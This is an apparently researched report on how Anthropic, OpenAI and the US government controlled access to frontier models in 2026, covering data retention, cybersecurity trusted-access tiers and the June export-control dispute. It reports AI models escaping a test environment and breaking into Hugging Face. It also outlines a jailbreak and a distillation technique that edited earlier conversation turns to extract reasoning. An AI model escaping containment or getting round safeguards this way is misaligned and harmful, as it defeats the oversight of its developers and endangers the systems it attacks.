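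Many businesses buy AI services under a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the seller promises not to keep their prompts or the answers. For Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, Anthropic instead required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, even when customers used the models through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

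The company's reason was that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless alone. A filter that checks one request and immediately discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without a record of normal traffic.

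The rule was a serious obstacle for some customers. Microsoft's standard policy is to retain none of its enterprise customers' data, so selling them Fable 5 conflicted with its contracts, according to Spokes.wiki's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which summarizes a report by the technology site InfoQ. Banks and law firms had similar trouble. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and amend their contracts. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not normally be permitted to.

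On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a compromise it had worked out with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, although the cloud provider bills for storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

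In November the system was still in private testing with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until they can join, so the large firms that complained have mostly got what they wanted. Other customers still have to accept 30-day retention.

### Usage caps and credits

From the first day, customers who pay by the token could use as much Fable 5 as they were willing to pay for. Anthropic planned to include it in fixed-fee subscriptions only until 22 June, and then charge subscribers for it through usage credits, which they buy on top of the subscription. It set this limit because it expected very high demand and was unsure of its capacity.

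The shutdown on 12 June ended this two-week offer after about three days. When Fable came back on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, after which they needed credits again. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel) reports that this allowance had returned for the Pro plan and for standard seats on the Team plan by the launch of Fable 5.2.

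The cap matters less because Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

Meanwhile, prices have fallen for customers who pay by the token, especially for agents that reread the same material many times. A job in which an agent rereads 5 million cached tokens, takes in 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000 cost $9.50 with Fable 5 in June and costs $4.60 with Fable 5.2, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache. Most of the saving comes from cached text, which fell from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens.

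### Countries, owners and identity checks

Anthropic sells Fable only in countries it supports, which do not include China. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore can't buy Claude, while a Singaporean competitor can. Mythos has had tighter limits. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only certain American organisations could use it, and the company was still discussing access for foreign partners with the US government.

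Such rules depend on the seller knowing who its customers are. When the government told Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some API customers to have someone verify their identity with a government document from a supported country before using certain advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder to open thousands of false accounts, but it also shuts out honest developers who have no acceptable document or don't want to hand one over.

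Resellers can get around country rules, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed, so Anthropic has also changed the API for everyone. Developers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Distillers had extracted the full reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic blocked this for new accounts in September and for all accounts with Fable 5.2. The company reported that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, and it expected the editing restriction to disrupt custom software for only a small number of customers.

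### How OpenAI divides its models

OpenAI had a two-tier system before Fable existed. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards and gave approved security researchers a version that refused less. The researchers could use it to hunt for bugs, study malware and analyze attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. OpenAI's ordinary customers did not have to wait for a separate public edition, whereas Anthropic's did between April and June. The two companies' arrangements have looked much alike since Fable's release.

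The division continued into the next generation. In its November benchmark results, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber on hacking tasks and Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's mainline model, on most other work. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in mid-November.

Anthropic defends this approach as the quickest safe way to give everyone most of a powerful model. Axios points out that it also suits the sellers, who can charge the public for the model while keeping its most dangerous abilities for customers they trust. The approach disadvantages security firms and researchers without approval, who may have to compete with others that have a better version of the same product.

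## How do trusted-access programmes choose who gets in?

Trusted-access programmes give approved people or organisations a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. The entry rules changed quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic chose the organisations itself. Since October, any security team has been able to apply, and Anthropic publishes its requirements and target review time. OpenAI has taken applications from individuals since February, though they can now get less access than in the summer.

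### Project Glasswing's members

On 7 April Anthropic named itself and 11 other organisations as members of Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source programs for flaws. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could ask for access through a separate scheme.

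Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the trial period. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. An agent that read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million would have cost $375 at those rates, so the full $100 million would have covered about 267,000 such jobs. The same job costs $120 with Mythos 5.2 at the rates Anthropic has charged since November. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

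In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and for suppliers whose code many other organisations use. It chose organisations based on how much harm a successful attack on their code could do. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

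Anthropic's test is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, but hardly any small company could pass it. Outsiders also couldn't check how Anthropic applied the test, because it did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two through its sources, the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. By then, according to Axios, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but it had admitted about 200.

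In August, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5's capabilities available to more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest danger comes from people who can prompt a model directly, because they can steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic therefore added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and began working with security companies to build it into their products.

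### The Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the cybersecurity filters on Claude Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals and gave them all the same level of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced a single programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Customers still need no approval to review code, fix known flaws or sort security alerts. They may need it for heavier work that the filters block, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

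Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the support page for applicants, sets out what each tier requires. The middle tier's name refers to a red team, a group that simulates attacks on an organisation to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
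| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | The same, plus a record of security testing | The same, plus authority to test critical systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
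| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

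Phishing-resistant sign-in relies on something a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Defense Access will also require it from 15 December, and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anyone who stole an approved user's key would get the relaxed filters too, which is presumably why Anthropic cares so much about how customers sign in.

The October rules were a large change for individuals. A freelance bug hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws to companies, can now get Defense Access and use Mythos on an ordinary paid subscription, though subscribers to Pro, the cheapest plan, must buy usage credits to do so.

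Under Defense Access, the filters still block most attack work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. A firm hired to attack its clients' systems would therefore get little from Defense Access. The test doesn't show how often the filters would interrupt someone investigating a break-in, because it consisted of the kind of work that Defense Access is not meant to cover.

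Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are banned for everyone. Members must also let Anthropic store their traffic to monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Glasswing's members, who were invited in the spring, moved into Specialized Access without having to reapply for the models they already used. The programme now takes applications, and newcomers must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that Red Team Access is not enough.

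### How a small testing firm would apply

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has six employees and registered 18 months ago. It uses Claude on a Team plan and often triggers the filters. It wants Red Team Access because its work is offensive security.

The firm's Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. Because approval does not carry over between accounts, the firm has to open an Enterprise or API account and apply from there. An administrator applies from the firm's email domain, gives its legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

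The firm then has to show that it really tests security. An established competitor needs just one of the following, in its own name:

- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a listing as an organisation that may assign CVE numbers, the reference numbers of publicly known software flaws
- a recent credit for finding such a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme

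The invented firm has none of these, so it must meet four conditions. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Only two of its testers hold the OSCP, a certificate awarded for a practical hacking exam, so it barely qualifies. If one of them left, the firm could still qualify by finding a new flaw in a product and being credited for it. Anthropic warns that meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval.

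The firm must also attest that its testers sign in with phishing-resistant methods, work on company devices and have passed background checks, and that it controls outbound network connections. A bank probably does all this already, but a firm of six may have to buy the equipment and stop people working on their own laptops. Applicants must also attest that they replace their API keys every seven days, although Anthropic's console activates Red Team Access only for workspaces where keys are switched off altogether.

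Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer. In the meantime, the firm gets Defense Access if it qualifies. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

Approval for Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems and research, but the firm earns its income by testing other companies' systems. To use Claude for clients, it needs a second approval, usually as a managed service. The application describes how the service runs and names a company officer who signs off on it. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week, so the whole process would take at least three weeks if the firm waited for the first approval before applying for the second. Using its access for a client before the second approval would be grounds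 for removal.

Data storage could cause further delay. The exemption from data retention covers only internal use, so Anthropic would store traffic from the client work, and the firm may need its clients' permission for that.

If a firm sold an online tool that let customers write their own prompts, Anthropic would not yet accept an application for that tool. A tester who worked alone could not get past Defense Access, whatever certificates they held.

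### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI let in individuals much earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In mid-April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who proved more about themselves could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

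OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changed. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in web software. The public version either blocked the request or offered a tool that checks for affected versions. The version for approved users wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live address, the approved users' version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for the attack and tested it on the vulnerable server.

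In August, OpenAI split access to Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with looser filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for penetration testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of both tiers on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with public settings and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%.

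Red members mainly got fewer refusals rather than a more skilful model. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some tasks, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, but GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up, and at a harder exploit test under its standard settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* states that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at every task, but OpenAI's results contradict this.

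Red now offers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it. OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, but according to its help page, customers still need separate approval to use it.

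| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
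| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Members with only Blue access get the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest general models. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue members, but for now they must choose between a newer model and a more permissive one.

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts Red applications only from businesses, so individuals can apply only for Blue, though some have Red as an exception. An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own an approved type of physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Support staff can't overrule a failed verification or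 explain the checks behind it.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed individual members to say their API access to Blue would end on 20 November. They could still use Blue through Codex, but would have to move to a business account to use it in their own software.

In the same email, OpenAI said that from 29 November it would train its models on Blue sessions in personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. These sessions can contain unfixed flaws in other companies' products. The plan also contradicted an earlier assurance, because OpenAI requires individual members to turn on a security setting that disables training. After complaints, OpenAI promised a way to opt out. Business accounts were exempt from the start.

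Organisations apply once, through an administrator. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It says no contract or purchase guarantees approval. The hypothetical testing firm could judge its chances much better from Anthropic's list of accepted documents than from these factors.

The firm would also have to check whether its paid work was allowed. OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with the owners' explicit permission, but it forbids them to use Daybreak for customers and refers customer-facing work to its partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners. Most are large companies, such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, though SpecterOps and NCC Group specialise in security. Partners may use the models for clients, but the clients do not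 get access themselves.

### Biology and Google

Approval for security work does not extend to biology. Anthropic's programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so even a member with Specialized Access faces the usual blocks on virology or toxicology. In August 2025, OpenAI described a separate route for biology, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, in the system card for GPT-5. The programme offered vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model, which would answer detailed dual-use questions but was still meant to refuse help with making weapons.

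Checking applicants is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A security firm can point to a flaw it found and the software's maker confirmed. A laboratory can show a biosafety approval or a licence to handle dangerous organisms, but these documents cover its building and procedures more than what a particular researcher wants to ask the model.

Google has also offered restricted models, including Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model. In April 2025 it made the model available free of charge to selected organisations, professionals and charities for research, and took requests for access through a form. Google also belongs to Glasswing and sells Claude through its cloud service. Google Cloud customers can join Anthropic's programme at any tier if they link their cloud project and agree to share data with Anthropic.

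### Who gets to compete

For decades, a security company's advantage came largely from its staff, data and equipment. Axios argued in June that access to models now matters too, and called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". Companies treat approval as valuable. ArmorCode and Cycode, which sell software-security tools, both publicised their admission to the earlier version of Anthropic's verification programme (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*; Cycode announcement). These announcements are not evidence that companies without approval have lost business, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published any.

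The largest security companies have gained access most easily. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare all had Mythos Preview in the spring, and all four are Daybreak partners. When Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models through partners' products, hospitals and water companies can buy better protection, but small security companies that can't join the programmes face stronger competitors.

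OpenAI has objected to this kind of favouritism from the beginning. Fouad Matin, one of its cybersecurity researchers, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company chose to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them as far as possible. Six months later, Anthropic opened its programme to applicants and published the requirements.

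These replies are convincing for basic defensive work. A small company can get Anthropic's Defense Access in a few days with documents any registered business has. Independent researchers can also get it, and OpenAI admits them to Blue. The complaint against Glasswing was much stronger between April and October, when Anthropic chose the members itself and most of their names were secret.

The replies are weaker for offensive work. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, although freelancers do a good deal of it. There is a reasonable security argument for this, because a company can control its employees' devices and check their backgrounds, and nobody does that for a freelancer. But a skilled freelancer can't qualify even by providing extra evidence. The published criteria also leave room for discretion. OpenAI has to judge who would strengthen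 the wider ecosystem, and a well-known company will find it easier to make that case.

The filters can shut out even well-known organisations. Over the summer, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into part of the model library Hugging Face. The staff who dealt with the break-in couldn't use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. He thought Daybreak Blue would close that gap. It can do so only for people approved before an attack, since even a two-day wait is long during one.

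Foreign applicants face further obstacles. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government, and when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain American organisations could use it. OpenAI was quicker to offer a restricted model abroad. Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Union when Anthropic had not offered comparable access to Mythos.

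Small organisations can also get help with the cost. In September, OpenAI announced $1 billion for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The support consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. It is for organisations that defend their own systems, such as electricity companies, local governments and charities, so it won't help a small security company compete with Cisco.

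Some approved defenders think the limits are still too strict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites researchers who say Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

The companies publish few figures about admissions. Glasswing had more than 200 members by June, and OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Neither company gives the number of members in each tier or the number of applicants it has refused. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue members by mistake because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

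A breakdown of application outcomes by company size and country would show whether small and foreign applicants do worse. An outside body could make the decisions or hear appeals. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets in, and the US government helps review Anthropic's top tier.

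## What changes when a government decides who may use a model?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases by American AI companies. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first released the model to a small group of customers whose names it gave to officials. Both interventions followed an executive order that had made government review of new models voluntary.

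### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days and works with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

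The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although lawyers and journalists often describe them as a wait before public release, so the public could wait longer. If a company handed over a model on 1 March, officials used the full 30 days, and the partners then got a three-week head start, ordinary customers would get the model on 21 April. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warned companies that buy models to treat the delay as a new risk of depending on those models.

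### How Fable 5 went offline

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and that officials did not object. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites other sources who said officials had made clear the release would be the first test of the new executive order.

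The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning. The White House asked the NSA for help, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

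The two sides disagree about what happened next. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

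Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it had to cut off Americans too. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Checking account holders' nationality would not have solved the problem. If a Texas company builds Fable into its customer-support software, the software sends Fable a request whenever an engineer on a temporary work visa uses it, even if he never opens a Claude account. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such indirect use could also break the rules, and advised companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model.

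### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

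The department relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreigners under this rule.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering someone's prompts is not a release of technology, because the customer gets text back without seeing the weights, source code or design. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered all foreigners.

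Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules on deemed exports don't cover that version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

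Export law was also a poor fit for the reported danger. If a jailbreak let criminals use Fable for hacking, American criminals could have used it too, but the order did not restrict Americans. It became a general recall only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

### The dispute over the danger

The government made its case mostly through unnamed officials. The case began with Anthropic's own warnings about the danger of Mythos-class models such as Fable. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official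 calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Officials already distrusted Anthropic over Mythos. They had approved access for 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak therefore probably triggered the order but was not the whole reason for it, which would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, a model the public could not buy.

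Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable had found a number of vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them could write it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

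Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one kind of answer, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

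Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line". She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a weaker Claude model that same week to take over a machine with ransomware.

Anthropic has the better argument about the Amazon report, because it named the models it had tested while officials gave no technical details in public. But the government may have seen more than this report, since other companies had also called and the NSA had made its own assessment. Fable had also been on sale for just three days, so the absence of a worse jailbreak was only mildly reassuring.

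According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model meets that standard, so the two sides needed a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to matter. Anthropic began drafting a system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion.

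### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations, which it did not name. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, calls them "government-approved". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government they were taking part. Approval would let the government keep a company off the list, which it may not be able to do if it only receives the names.

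The request was consistent with an official's statement to Axios on 13 June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits and used about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI said Sol was still below "Critical", the highest danger level in its own rules, because it had not managed a complete attack alone, though it had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers.

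OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

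The White House rejected reports that it had given OpenAI approval. An official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That was correct under the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best model in an evening, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. One person had already described the Fable letter to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

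Hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the Fable order, because the government also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That history may have made officials harsher.

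The two interventions affected customers very differently. Developers waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5 for two more weeks, but those who had already built software on Fable lost access to it.

### The end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July.

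As concessions, Anthropic added a filter for the Amazon technique and promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that the terms need careful scrutiny. The executive order leaves the Commerce Department's existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick could send another such letter.

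Anthropic accepts government control in principle and says officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, with the same rules for every developer. OpenAI objected more narrowly to limiting a new model to a small group of customers known to the government.

One argument for letting officials help choose who gets access is that they may know about a foreign company's ties to a hostile state when the seller doesn't. Companies can also be secretive, as Anthropic mostly was about its choices for Glasswing. But the government didn't publish its criteria either, and a business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could not tell whether OpenAI or the White House had excluded it.

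### Allied countries

Foreign governments and companies had wanted Mythos since April. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Eleven days later the American order barred access for every foreign national without a licence. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else.

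Anthropic tried to calm the alarm that the order caused abroad. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders at the G7 summit in France on 17 June to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. In Seoul, another Anthropic executive told reporters he expected the models to be available again within days.

Fable became available again in all countries at once, but Mythos 5, like its September successor, went to American organisations first. A foreign hospital or bank that wants the restricted model now depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

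### Review since August

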